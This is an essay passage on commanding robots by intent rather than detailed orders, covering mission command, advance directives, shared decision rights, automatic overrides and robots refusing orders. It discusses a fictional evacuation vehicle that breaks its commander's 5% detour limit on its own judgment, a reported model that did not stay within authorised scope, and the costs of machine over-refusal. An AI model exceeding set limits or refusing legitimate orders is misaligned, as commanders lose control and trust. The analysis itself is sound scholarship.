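Newer models need less help on this kind of puzzle. In a later test by the same group, OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles without a checker, but only about 53% of the renamed ones. These were text puzzles with complete information, so they don't show how well a model plans for three robots in a damaged building. A checker is still useful with a good model, because a 2% error rate produces 20 bad plans in every thousand.

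In the Linköping scheme, the software checks each assignment against the constraints as it builds the plan. Doherty and Heintz found that proving no valid plan existed took a lot of work. The number of messages between the aircraft fell exponentially as the time limit moved away from the shortest possible one. The check may therefore take longest when the operator is most pressed for time.

The checker also tests a plan only against the constraints it has received. If a language model has turned the courtyard ban into a rule for ground robots, a checker using that rule will approve the drone's flight. The check is much more valuable if the constraint doesn't come from the language model. For example, the operator could take a few seconds to draw the courtyard on the map herself and mark it as closed at every height.

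The plan can also become invalid after the check. Miller wanted the planner to keep monitoring the mission and report when equipment failures, headwinds or enemy action made success unlikely. For the search robots, this means checking again whenever they change their route.

### Asking when the order is unclear

HARMONIC's questions about the keys came from a list in its script. Such a list is reliable for gaps that the designer foresaw. A similar script for building searches might make the robot ask which building the operator meant, but the robot would ask about flying over the courtyard only if somebody had put that question on the list.

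Allen Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used a language model to find ambiguities as they came up. The model proposes several next actions and scores each one. The robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold. If only one is left, the robot goes ahead with it, and if several are left, it asks the operator to choose. For example, if going round the courtyard scores 0.50, flying over it scores 0.45, and the threshold is 0.2, the drone asks which one the operator wants.

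The researchers set the threshold using example tasks with known right answers. This lets them guarantee a chosen average success rate, such as 85%, as long as a person answers the questions correctly and new tasks resemble the examples. The guarantee may not cover an order in an unfamiliar kind of building or from an operator who uses different expressions.

Answering questions also takes up the operator's attention, which robots that plan are supposed to save. If seven robots each ask three questions that take 20 seconds apiece to answer, the operator spends seven minutes on them before the search begins. The robots can reduce this time by asking once for the whole team, since the answer about the courtyard is probably the same for all of them.

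A robot that has lost radio contact in the basement of the east building can't ask questions. If rubble then blocks the stairs and the only other exit leads through the courtyard, the robot has only its original order to work from, and that order doesn't include the reason the courtyard was closed.

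## Can robots be commanded by intent instead of detailed orders?

The robot in the basement could decide sensibly whether to cross the courtyard if it knew why the operator had closed it. If she was worried that a damaged wall might fall on someone, the robot could drive through, because it would risk only itself. If a rescue helicopter was about to land there, the robot should stay where it is. A firefighter who had heard the reason could work this out without radio contact.

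Mission command depends on telling subordinates the reasons for an order and letting them choose the method. Whether this can work with a robot depends on how much it relies on the order itself and how much on the person who receives it.

### Why armies leave the method to subordinates

Mission command, later known as *Auftragstaktik*, began in the nineteenth-century Prussian army. According to *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, Prussian generals developed it mainly because new technology had made armies faster and spread them over longer distances, so nobody could direct a whole battle from the centre any more.

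Suppose a colonel has orders to cross a bridge and finds it in ruins. His headquarters is an hour's ride away, so an answer will take at least two hours. If he knows that he is supposed to reach the far bank before an enemy supply column passes, he can cross at a ford upstream without waiting for an answer that may never arrive. But if he misunderstands the purpose and thinks the army wants to hold the crossing itself, he may spend the day guarding the ruins.

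NATO describes mission command as centralised intent with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* warns that this idea is empty if subordinates only execute, because even the Russian army, with its rigid orders from above, leaves execution to lower ranks. Subordinates must be able to decide more than how to carry out an order. By this standard, a robot that only picks its path to a marked doorway isn't under mission command.

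The US Army bases mission command on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance (Jensen and Kwon, 2025, *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*). A mission-type order states the result to achieve but not the method. Disciplined initiative means acting independently to reach the desired end state within the commander's intent. The British Army's list differs slightly but also includes trust and mutual understanding (Centre for Army Leadership, 2024).

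The commander still has to supervise. The Australian Army Research Centre criticises commanders who use mission command as a reason not to, and says that the right amount of guidance depends on how well the two sides understand and trust each other. One safeguard is the back brief, in which the subordinate explains the plan to the commander before carrying it out. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) claims that even among people, differences in trust within units are enough to make mission command excellent in some and poor in others.

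### Human command instead of constant control

Hepworth and colleagues want to extend this tradition to robots. They propose "meaningful human command" as a replacement for meaningful human control, which they understand as direct oversight of a machine by someone who can intervene. They consider such oversight too demanding in war because it needs a radio link that the enemy can jam and slows the machine to human speed. They also see little sense in buying an autonomous robot and then withholding the freedom that makes it useful.

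Under their proposal, the commander gives the robot an intent, limits and an acceptable level of risk, and the robot chooses how to proceed. The robot can also divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines, much as the aircraft in the Linköping scheme do. Designers build in constraints and preferences that reflect the legal, ethical and military considerations a commander would apply, rather than trying to predict every action. Commanders learn the robots' limits by training with them.

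Hepworth and colleagues expect robots to have the equivalent of a rank, which would show what missions a robot is fit for and how much initiative it may use. A rank could also mislead people, and they recognise that soldiers may read too much into a robot's behaviour. In their example, a driverless supply vehicle keeps close to the platoon sergeant because its software gives too much weight to familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The soldiers might mistake this for loyalty and trust the vehicle because of it.

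### Advance control directives

The term "meaningful human command" comes from Kate Devitt's earlier proposal, *Meaningful Human Command* (2023). Devitt looked for a way to keep commanders responsible for machines that act too fast for a person to follow, or too slowly for anyone to keep paying attention. She proposed an "advance control directive", in which a commander states what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. She modelled it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which a patient states which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

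The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They run the mission in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence that reacts in milliseconds or speeding up an undersea patrol that lasts for weeks, so that the commander can judge the system's decisions at a human pace. Devitt suggests nine kinds of content for the final document:

- the machine's capabilities and weaknesses
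- the conditions it can work in, such as terrain and weather
- the missions and parameters that the commander authorises
- the legal and other rules that apply
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- who is responsible for which functions
- safety procedures
- what to do about a damaged machine
- what the machine must record for later review

When contact returns, the machine transmits its record. Devitt's less controversial examples include robots that search for trapped miners in tunnels. She also wants the directive to cover failures to act, such as whether an uncrewed vessel should help people on a stranded boat if doing so would reveal the vessel's position.

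The two proposals differ in how much the robot can decide for itself. Devitt's machine can't deviate from the actions the commander authorised, so it may go round a fallen tree only if the directive allows such a detour. The robot Hepworth and colleagues propose can work out from the commander's intent that it should go round the tree.

Devitt acknowledges a serious problem with her model. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but much evidence shows that they often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and it is hard to discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that people can restrict a machine to functions for which planning works. But she also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. A directive that lists the authorised actions for every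 scenario looks more like that plan than like mission command, and it seems better suited to a tunnel search than to a battle.

### Which principles apply to a machine?

In 2020 Robert Bunker, a security researcher at the US Army War College, judged whether each of the Army's seven principles could apply to a machine. Hepworth and colleagues started from his ratings and revised four.

| Principle | What it asks of a subordinate | Bunker's rating | Rating by Hepworth and colleagues |
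| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual trust | To trust the commander and earn trust in return | No | No |
| Shared understanding | To see the problem and purpose as the commander does | Partly | Yes, as a working model of the mission |
| Commander's intent | To act towards the purpose and end state | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | To work from a result without a set method | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | To act independently within the intent | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
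| Risk acceptance | To take sensible risks for the mission | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | To do the task well | Yes | Not rated again |

Viher's (2020) review gives Bunker's reasons for the ratings in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. Competence and risk acceptance can apply to machines because software can calculate them, but trust can't, because it is partly an emotion and grows out of shared experiences. A machine can share an understanding of a situation's logic but not its moral side. Intent, orders and initiative apply to machines only where mathematics can define the problem well. Computers had beaten people at chess, go and poker, which have fixed rules, but Bunker considered people better at dealing with the complexity of a battlefield.

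Bunker therefore regarded mission command as "solely meant for human-to-human" command, according to the abstract in Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). In the same month, Michael (2020), in *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called the seven principles a wise approach to using such weapons. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Bunker asked whether a machine can be a subordinate, while Michael mainly asked how a commander should use one. Michael also insisted that the commander remain the ultimate decision-maker.

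The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. A commander can have confidence in a vehicle because it has done the same job well many times, even though the vehicle does not trust him. Michael cites a survey by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider in which troops who direct air strikes from the ground considered drones riskier and less trustworthy than crewed aircraft. However, those with more experience of drones were more likely to prefer them.

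I find the "yes" for risk acceptance too generous. Software can estimate that a route carries a 4% risk of detection, but someone still has to decide whether 4% is acceptable for the wounded soldier on board. The commander is accountable for the risk the soldier bears. Unless the commander has told the vehicle how much risk to take, it only estimates the risk.

The four upgrades have weaker support than the original ratings. Hepworth and colleagues refer to recent advances in AI, but argue mostly from a story they wrote about an evacuation, which illustrates what they mean by initiative. The vehicle in the story understands the commander's intent because they wrote it that way, so the story is not evidence that a real machine has initiative.

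### A wounded soldier and a 5% limit

In the story, an attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of immediate surgery. Aircraft can't collect him because of the threat from missiles on the ground, so the commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle aloud what he wants, and it offers three routes.

| Route | Advantage | Disadvantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct, over open ground | Fastest | Highest risk of detection, and may draw fire on the unit |
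| Off-road, partly under trees | Some cover at a reasonable speed | Debris may block the track |
| Through steep, narrow terrain | Best concealed | Slow, and may exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The commander chooses the route under the trees. He tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, to report at once if its exposure rises above the normal limits, and to notify him with a recommendation if a detour adds more than 5% to the total travel time. The vehicle repeats the mission, the route and the main constraints back to him.

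If the trip should take an hour, the 5% limit is three minutes. The slowdown on the dusty track adds 2 to 3%, or between one and two minutes, which is well within the vehicle's authority. The detour round the fallen tree adds 7%, or four minutes and 12 seconds, which is over the limit. In the message that fails to get through, the vehicle also warns that the detour increases the risk of mechanical trouble and reports that the soldier is stable. It then sends another message saying that it is going ahead to save time, and the commander approves when the vehicle is already partway round.

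Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the vehicle exceeded its limit. They still regard the detour as proper initiative, the kind expected of a human subordinate, because it served the commander's intent to save the soldier, stay under cover and avoid delay.

### Did the vehicle exceed its authority?

The commander asked for notice and a recommendation, but he didn't say whether the vehicle had to wait for an answer. If he wanted only notice, the vehicle did what it could, but the radio failed. If he wanted to decide, the vehicle made a decision that was his to make. Hepworth and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they call the detour "originally unapproved". A sergeant who had served under this commander for a year would probably know which he meant.

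The 5% is also ambiguous. If it applies to the whole trip, the vehicle had already used about half of its allowance before it reached the tree. If it applies to each deviation separately, the vehicle could make three detours of 4% each, adding 12% to the trip, without having to report.

A subordinate can reasonably claim to have shown initiative in breaking a limit if the order didn't provide for what happened, asking would do more harm than good, and staying within the limit would defeat the order's purpose. This doesn't apply to every limit. A ban on driving through a field hospital protects people who have nothing to do with the evacuation, so the vehicle shouldn't break it to save four minutes, or even to save the soldier.

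The detour does fairly well on these tests. The commander had provided for delays but not for a dead radio. If the vehicle had to drive back four minutes to regain contact and then return, asking would take eight minutes, nearly twice the delay added by the detour. The detour also exceeded the limit by only 72 seconds. On the other hand, the soldier was stable, which makes an eight-minute delay easier to accept, and the commander had given an explicit figure. An article from SWCS, the US Army's special warfare school, describes clear end states and explicit risk parameters as the basis of disciplined initiative, so overriding such a parameter needs a better reason than filling a gap in the order does.

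I think the vehicle made a defensible choice under a poor order, but the rule behind the choice is dangerous because it has no upper limit. If a vehicle without radio contact may exceed 5% whenever the purpose seems to require it, the order leaves open whether it may also add 20% or 40%.

The commander gave his approval when the vehicle was already partway round, and turning back might have taken longer than going on. His approval shows that continuing was the best choice at that point, but not that he would have allowed the detour at the start.

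Suppose the vehicle breaks down on the detour and the soldier dies. This doesn't make the decision wrong. If the detour carried a 3% risk of a fatal breakdown, and eight minutes of delay would have raised the soldier's risk of dying by 5 percentage points, then going ahead was right. An inquiry should therefore examine what information the software had and how good its estimates were.

The inquiry would probably find other faults, though. The commander had seen estimates of the chance of mechanical failure when he compared the routes, but his order limited only time and exposure. The vehicle warned that the detour would raise the mechanical risk, but the warning didn't get through, and the vehicle had no limit on that risk to apply. The commander might also have had an unstated reason for wanting to hear about detours, such as needing to warn a nearby unit that had orders to fire on unknown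 vehicles. The vehicle would then have treated the 5% only as a limit on delay, while the commander was also using it to keep track of where the vehicle was.

### What people leave unsaid

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* recounts that the American strategist John Boyd thought the German system worked because of what superiors and subordinates did not need to tell each other. An order can be short because the officer who receives it has had much the same training as the officer who gives it. The main difficulty with machines is that they lack this shared training.

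Jensen and Kwon describe how soldiers acquire this common background through map exercises, war games and rehearsals. They believe a soldier could express an intent to a swarm of robots if the software had the same reference points, and they want the Army to collect these as data. Some of this should be possible, since a current language model can suggest several reasons for closing a courtyard. Bunker's view that machines can handle only well-defined problems therefore looks more doubtful than it did in 2020. But a model's general knowledge doesn't include what the commander said at this morning's briefing, or what he always means by "notify me".

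A robot may also know its limits and still exceed them. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which reportedly had not stayed reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

It is also hard to state an intent precisely enough for software. Taken literally, "concealment over speed" means preferring a 90-minute route with a 10% risk of detection to a 40-minute route with an 11% risk, which no commander with a badly wounded soldier would want. The commander in the story partly avoids this by limiting the total time. He would still have to say how many minutes a given reduction in risk is worth, and he may not know until he sees the alternatives.

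Testing can't remove these problems. If a vehicle completes 300 varied test missions without wrongly exceeding its authority, the testers can be 95% confident that it does so in fewer than about 1% of missions of that kind. To get the figure below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 missions without such an error. These figures apply only if real missions resemble the tests. Armies use mission command because something may happen that nobody foresaw, so the tests are least likely to include the cases that matter most.

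The enemy will also look for such cases. Devitt gives the example of software that identifies a truck with 95% confidence when the enemy has put up cardboard wheels to fool it. The evacuation story has a similar weakness. If a robot gains authority when it loses contact, an enemy with a jammer can free it from its commander's limits.

### Deciding beforehand what to do without a radio

Supporters of command by intent can answer several of these objections by pointing out that a commander can give a robot less freedom than a lieutenant. The commander can let it choose its route and speed but not whom to rescue or when to fire, and can make some limits absolute.

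Certification can be just as narrow. The vehicle in the story had months of training and evaluation for this type of mission. It would make sense to certify it for a specific task, such as carrying casualties through woodland, and to require a new test before it does the same in a city. That certificate would have a definite meaning, unlike a general rating for "initiative".

The commander can also agree with the operators beforehand on what the robot will do if it loses contact. Pilots have long had such rules. If the radio fails in cloud, a pilot generally continues on the last assigned route, so controllers can predict where the aircraft will go and keep others away. Many commercial drones fly back to their starting point when they lose the link, but no single rule suits every mission.

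| What the robot does without contact | When this works well | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stops and waits | Stopping is safe and the task isn't urgent | A jammer can halt the mission |
| Returns to where it last had contact | The way back is short and clear | It loses time, and the enemy may predict its route |
| Continues within its existing limits | The limits leave enough room for surprises | It gets stuck if every option breaks a limit |
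| Continues within wider limits that the commander set beforehand | Delay is dangerous and the extra freedom endangers few other people | A jammer can trigger the wider limits |

The evacuation order needed only one more sentence, such as "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10% as long as you stay under cover, but beyond that you must go back until you can reach me." The vehicle would then have had the authority to take the 7% detour. The commander would have had to foresee only that the radio might fail, which is easy to expect in a war, and not that a tree would fall. The same sentence would also have covered a flooded track or a crater.

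This also restricts what an enemy can achieve by jamming. The wider limits would let the robot make a somewhat longer drive, but they wouldn't have to let it use a weapon or enter a forbidden area.

A rehearsal can reveal some of what the commander has left unsaid. Before the vehicle leaves, its software could simulate the mission with a blocked track and no radio, and show the commander the result. If he sees the vehicle detour past the unit that has orders to fire, he will remember to forbid it. The back brief would then cover likely departures from the plan as well as the plan itself. Devitt's commander has time for this before a long patrol, but a commander under fire mostly doesn't.

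People also misread orders, so robots should be compared with real subordinates rather than perfect ones. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* describes the gap between what a superior wants and what a subordinate does as first of all a problem between humans. But an army can usually ask a lieutenant how he understood an order, and it has long experience of the mistakes lieutenants make.

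### What real robots have done

The evacuation vehicle is fictional, and Devitt proposes a method without reporting a trial of it. According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the US Army's Command of Robotic Systems programme tries to fit robots into the "intent, trust and understanding cycle" between commanders and soldiers, and combines AI with mission command software to help soldiers plan and carry out missions.

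Real robots have separately shown some of the necessary abilities. They can continue a task alone, and software can enforce limits on them. In the Subterranean Challenge, robots kept exploring without radio contact and delivered their results when they regained it. Ukrainian crews launch some drones expecting to lose the link. On the pier at Pensacola, KAoS rules stopped a robot from following an order by someone who had no authority over it.

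Unlike the evacuation vehicle, the Bluebottle, an uncrewed surveillance vessel that Devitt describes, has less authority when things become difficult. It crosses the ocean by itself, but people take over remotely when it has to avoid a collision or otherwise needs human oversight. This is cautious but requires a working link. Ground robots in Ukraine do carry wounded soldiers, but mostly under remote control.

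No robot in these cases recognised that its order no longer fitted the situation and broke a limit to serve the order's purpose. An army could test for this safely by giving the same order to experienced sergeants and to a driverless vehicle carrying a dummy in place of a casualty, then blocking the track and cutting the radio. Officers would judge each decision without knowing who or what made it or how it turned out. In some trials, the right decision should be to stay within the limit and wait, because otherwise a vehicle that always drives on would score perfectly.

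## When should the robot's decision prevail over the person's?

The evacuation vehicle took its detour because it couldn't reach the commander. The harder case is when the person can answer and disagrees with the software. Hepworth and colleagues describe ways of organising command by who holds the "decision rights", and a team can give a robot the right to make one kind of decision but not others. A robot might overrule people by deciding who does which job, taking over the controls, or refusing an order. Someone who is happy for a robot to assign jobs in a workshop may still not want it to take over the steering of a vehicle.

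### Letting the robot assign the jobs

*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) compared three ways of assigning jobs in a small imitation factory. Each of 24 participants built a Lego model with a human assistant and a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms. The model came in eight kits of parts. For each kit, the team had to fetch and check the parts, then put them together. The robot could only fetch. Two workers couldn't use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

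Every participant tried all three arrangements, in varying order. In one, the participant assigned all the jobs. In another, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the third, the robot assigned everything. The robot always chose the order of the jobs and told people when to start, so participants never had complete control.

The robot planned with a program called Tercio, which used the time each team member needed for each job. Tercio first looks for an assignment that spreads the work evenly. It then orders the jobs by simulating the work from start to finish, checking before it places each job whether the team can still meet its deadlines. The most even assignment may not be the fastest, because two workers may need the same station at the same time. Tercio therefore repeats the process with other assignments, for 25 rounds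 in this experiment, and keeps the best complete schedule.

| Who assigned the jobs | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Both | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team finished 347 seconds sooner when the robot assigned the jobs than when the participant did, but 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. The assembly itself took only 11% less time. Participants assigned the whole team's jobs just once, so they would probably have planned faster with practice. A factory that uses the same schedule all week would also gain much less from quick planning.

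Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to want some say. One participant found planning for three workers "a headache". Another disagreed: "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign the jobs but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

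### What people did with their authority

Participants tended to give themselves too much to do. *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay and Shah, 2014) reports that participants took on about 400 seconds of work when they chose their own jobs, compared with 352 seconds when the robot assigned them. They may have distrusted their teammates, wanted to be generous, or wanted an important role.

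Sharing authority also changed how people worked with the robot. Participants who assigned everyone's jobs often had a teammate fetch the parts they needed. Those who chose only their own jobs more often fetched their own parts, which kept their work separate from the robot's. A manager who gives workers partial control as a compromise may therefore get a team that cooperates less.

Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a person in the robot's place to find out whether people react this way to any co-leader. The human co-leader fetched kits at the robot's slow pace of two minutes each and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while an experimenter secretly ran Tercio. Participants rated the human co-leader higher for trust, respect and understanding, although the same software made the plans. When participants chose only their own jobs, they took on about 11% less work than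 the software would have given them, whereas alongside the robot they took on 12% more. But extra authority improved their opinion of the robot more than of the human.

The participants were students and young professionals whose jobs the robot didn't threaten, and each worked with it for a single 90-minute session. The assistant was an experimenter who worked at a nearly constant speed and took no part in the planning, but a real colleague might object to an unfair share of the work. The software also had all the information it needed, whereas a foreman may know something it doesn't, such as that one worker has a sore back. Gombolay and Shah point out that people often have to keep some authority because they can't give the software everything they know.

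Software can learn some of what it doesn't know about the people on a team. *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020) presents a scheduler that gives people varied jobs to find out what they are good at and how quickly they improve. In an experiment with people, this kind of exploration made teams more efficient and helped them work together more smoothly. It is better suited to learning about skills that affect working times than to detecting problems such as a sore back.

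### The price of not planning

A later paper, *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017), found a drawback to letting the robot plan. Twenty people did a similar Lego task, but each experienced only one of the three arrangements. After about 200 seconds, an experimenter stopped the work and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next. The researchers counted both the wrong jobs participants named and the right ones they missed.

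When the robot assigned the jobs, participants made an average of 2.1 mistakes about current jobs, compared with 0.7 when they shared the decision. They made an average of 7.9 mistakes about past jobs, compared with 3.4 when they assigned everything themselves. They could study the schedule for three minutes beforehand, so a printed plan doesn't seem to replace the understanding people get from making one. These results fit the general loss of awareness under automation. Participants were also less confident about their answers when the robot planned, so they had some idea that they had lost track.

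*Plan or not* (2014) found no significant loss of awareness when a person and a remote robot worked as peers instead of supervisor and subordinate, though this doesn't rule out a loss. It suggests that people may keep track better if they see the robot's individual actions as well as its larger goals.

Gombolay and colleagues recommend that the person keep the main authority if they will probably have to step in, or if their performing poorly would have serious consequences. Otherwise, they would let the robot decide. Suppose someone who has lost track of the team's work needs an extra 20 minutes to reorganise the team after a breakdown. In the 2015 experiment, the robot's planning saved just under six minutes per completed Lego model, so it would save time overall if breakdowns affected fewer than about 29% of the models. Most factories could meet that condition easily. In a collapsed building,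 someone could die because of the 20-minute delay, so average time saved is the wrong measure.

People may care as much about what work they receive as about who assigns it. In two further experiments with the same robot, participants preferred schedules that respected their wishes, but they also liked to be kept busy. The researchers warn that giving people their favourite jobs can backfire if it leaves them idle.

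### When either side can take the controls

When a robot assigns jobs, people have time to object, but when it takes over the controls, the effect is immediate. Jiang and Arkin (2015) call a team "mixed-initiative" only if both people and robots may seize control. Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, built such a system for a small wheeled robot. The operator can drive with a joypad, or click on a destination and let the robot drive. Either the operator or a separate program can switch between these two modes.

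The program compares the robot's speed towards its destination with the speed it should reach on the same map without unexpected obstacles. A short pause is normal, so the program keeps a running average of the shortfall:

new average = 0.06 × latest shortfall + 0.94 × old average

In the first version, the program switched drivers when this average exceeded 0.07 metres per second. If a robot that had been doing well stopped completely, which the program counts as a shortfall of 0.1, the average would pass the limit at the 20th reading. The program still switched too often in a pilot test. Chiou and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed limit with more gradual categories and prevented the program from switching while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably trying to get out of a tight space.

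In a test of the new version, 16 people drove a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, false laser readings made it harder for the robot to drive itself. In another, the operator had to solve puzzles. The trip took 374 seconds on average when both the operator and the program could switch control, 392 when only the program could, and 419 when only the operator could. But the same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain some of the improvement. When both could switch control, the program made an average of only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches per run.

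The benefit was less clear with a real robot. Twelve people drove one through offices to find hazard signs and stuffed animals, which stood for casualties. They took 328 seconds when only they could switch control modes, 350 when the program could switch too, and 366 by remote control alone. The difference between 328 and 350 may be due to chance, but switches rose from 9 to 15 per run.

Chiou and colleagues attribute this to a "conflict for control". An operator might leave the planned route to look at a hazard sign more closely. Because the program measured progress towards the destination, it would treat the detour as poor driving and give control to the robot. The operator would then take it back.

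The researchers suggest that the program should try to predict what the operator intends, explain why it proposes to switch, and negotiate the handover. Negotiation would prevent a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre. But if the operator can always refuse, the program can't correct an operator who is confident and wrong.

A program can also learn from experience who should drive. Chiou and colleagues cite a method by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes (2020) that tries to minimise human effort, including the effort of rescuing the robot after a failure. For example, if driving past an obstacle takes an operator one minute and rescuing a stuck robot takes five, the robot should drive when its chance of getting stuck is below 20%. The program's estimates of that chance are poor at first, so it sometimes has to let the robot try to improve them.

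Andrew Fuchs, Andrea Passarella and Marco Conti have trained a similar "manager" that learns which member of a team should make the next decision. They tested it with simulated agents in place of people. Real operators' skills would change with how often the manager picked them. If it always picks the better driver, a slightly weaker operator gets less practice, drives worse and is then picked even less often. A manager that only maximises immediate performance could therefore produce the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

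### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

Fighter aircraft provide some of the best evidence for letting software overrule a person. Since 2014, many American F-16s have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin developed. The system predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored terrain map. If a crash is about to become unavoidable, it rolls the jet upright, pulls up hard, and returns control to the pilot.

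A pilot who is disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from a tight turn may fly into the ground. In 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona and his jet went into a steep dive. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system pulled it up. The system had been credited with saving eight pilots and seven aircraft by the time its developers won the 2018 Collier Trophy, an American aviation award. Later counts exceed ten pilots. These cases are convincing even without a controlled experiment because the jets were within seconds of hitting the ground.

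This system avoids the conflict that troubled Chiou's operators because its goal hardly ever changes. Pilots almost always need to avoid hitting a mountain, while an operator may have a good reason to leave a route. The system also waits until a competent pilot would already have reacted, acts for only a few seconds, and lets the pilot override it. Its designers prioritized avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way over preventing collisions, because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

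An override can be dangerous even when its purpose is narrow. Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2018 and 2019, false readings activated it repeatedly on two flights, the crews failed to regain control, and 346 people died. Software that can overrule a pilot should act only on reliable evidence of danger, and the pilot should be able to stop it quickly if that evidence is wrong.

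### Refusing an order

A robot that refuses an order can prevent the operator from getting what she wants, even though it doesn't take control of anything. *"Sorry, I Can't Do That"* (Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz, 2015) proposed five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts an instruction. The examples below apply them to the search robot.

| What the robot checks | A reason to refuse |
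| --- | --- |
| Whether it knows how to do the task | Its software has no routine for closing a gas valve |
| Whether it is physically able to | It has no arm |
| Whether it can do it now, given its other goals | It is pulling a casualty out of the building |
| Whether its role obliges it to obey this person | The order comes from a bystander |
| Whether the action would break a rule or moral norm | The only route would take it over an injured person |

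A robot that refuses an order should also give its reason, so that the person can correct a mistake. In one demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot to walk forward on a table. It refused because there was no support beyond the edge, but walked once the person promised to catch it. In another, it refused to switch off its obstacle detection because the person had no authority to order this.

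When a robot refuses an order because of knowledge, ability or timing, the refusal usually gives the person useful information. The planners in Playbook and the Linköping scheme already reject tasks that they can't complete. A refusal based on role protects the chain of command, as when the KAoS rules stopped the lieutenant at Pensacola from using a robot that wasn't in his team. The dispute is mainly about moral refusals, in which the robot rejects an order that it can carry out and that the person has the authority to give.

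The main argument for letting robots refuse orders on moral grounds is that people give bad orders. An operator may be exhausted, misinformed or malicious, and may not see the injured person in front of the robot. Soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and an army that replaced them with perfectly obedient machines would lose that protection.

The main argument against letting software refuse orders is that it may misjudge the situation. Suppose that one order in 10,000 would cause serious wrongful harm, and that the software rejects 99% of such orders but also 1% of proper ones. In 10,000 orders, it would reject about 100 proper ones and one harmful one. As with the Patriot's alarms, operators would learn that a refusal is nearly always a mistake and would override it by habit. An enemy who understood the rule could also exploit it, for instance by painting medical symbols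 on ammunition trucks.

A further difficulty is that the robot on the table relied on a promise it couldn't check. Robots can also influence people. In an earlier experiment, Briggs and Scheutz had a robot protest when people ordered it to knock down a tower it had built, and some people gave up on the order. A protest can therefore stop a good order as well as a bad one.

It makes sense to let the robot refuse an order when waiting is safe and someone can quickly review the order. If the order could kill someone, overriding the refusal could require a second person who has seen the robot's reason for refusing. This takes time and works badly under fire, where refusing to move may also get people killed.

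### Should machines direct soldiers?

Military writers often call a team in which people direct machines a "centaur", after the creature with a human head and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs* (2023), Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke argue that many future teams will look more like the minotaur, which had a bull's head on a human body. In these teams, software would make the decisions and people would carry them out.

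Sparrow and Henschke start from the observation that computers can compare many plans quickly, but robots still have trouble with rough ground and delicate objects. At Fort Campbell, software could direct dozens of drones, while the ground robots couldn't reliably enter buildings. An army that gave people and machines the work each does best might therefore have software direct soldiers. If this won battles, its enemies would have to do the same. Sparrow and Henschke also think that if such teams saved soldiers' lives, commanders could have a moral reason to use them.

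This argument is plausible for some decisions. Software might well be better than a lieutenant at dividing loads among six soldiers. But deciding whether a bridge is worth three lives requires a judgement about the purpose of the mission, which faster calculation doesn't provide. Command also includes accountability, and software can't be held accountable. The argument therefore supports letting machines direct soldiers within limits set by people better than it supports putting machines in command.

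*Artificial Intelligence and US Military Cadets' Attitudes about Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) found that cadets preferred human-robot teams to be led by humans. In the Lego experiments, people wanted the robot to assign the work, but they were choosing between planning it themselves and leaving it to the robot, whereas the cadets were choosing between human and machine leaders. When Gombolay and colleagues put a human in the robot's place, their participants also trusted and respected the human more than the robot.

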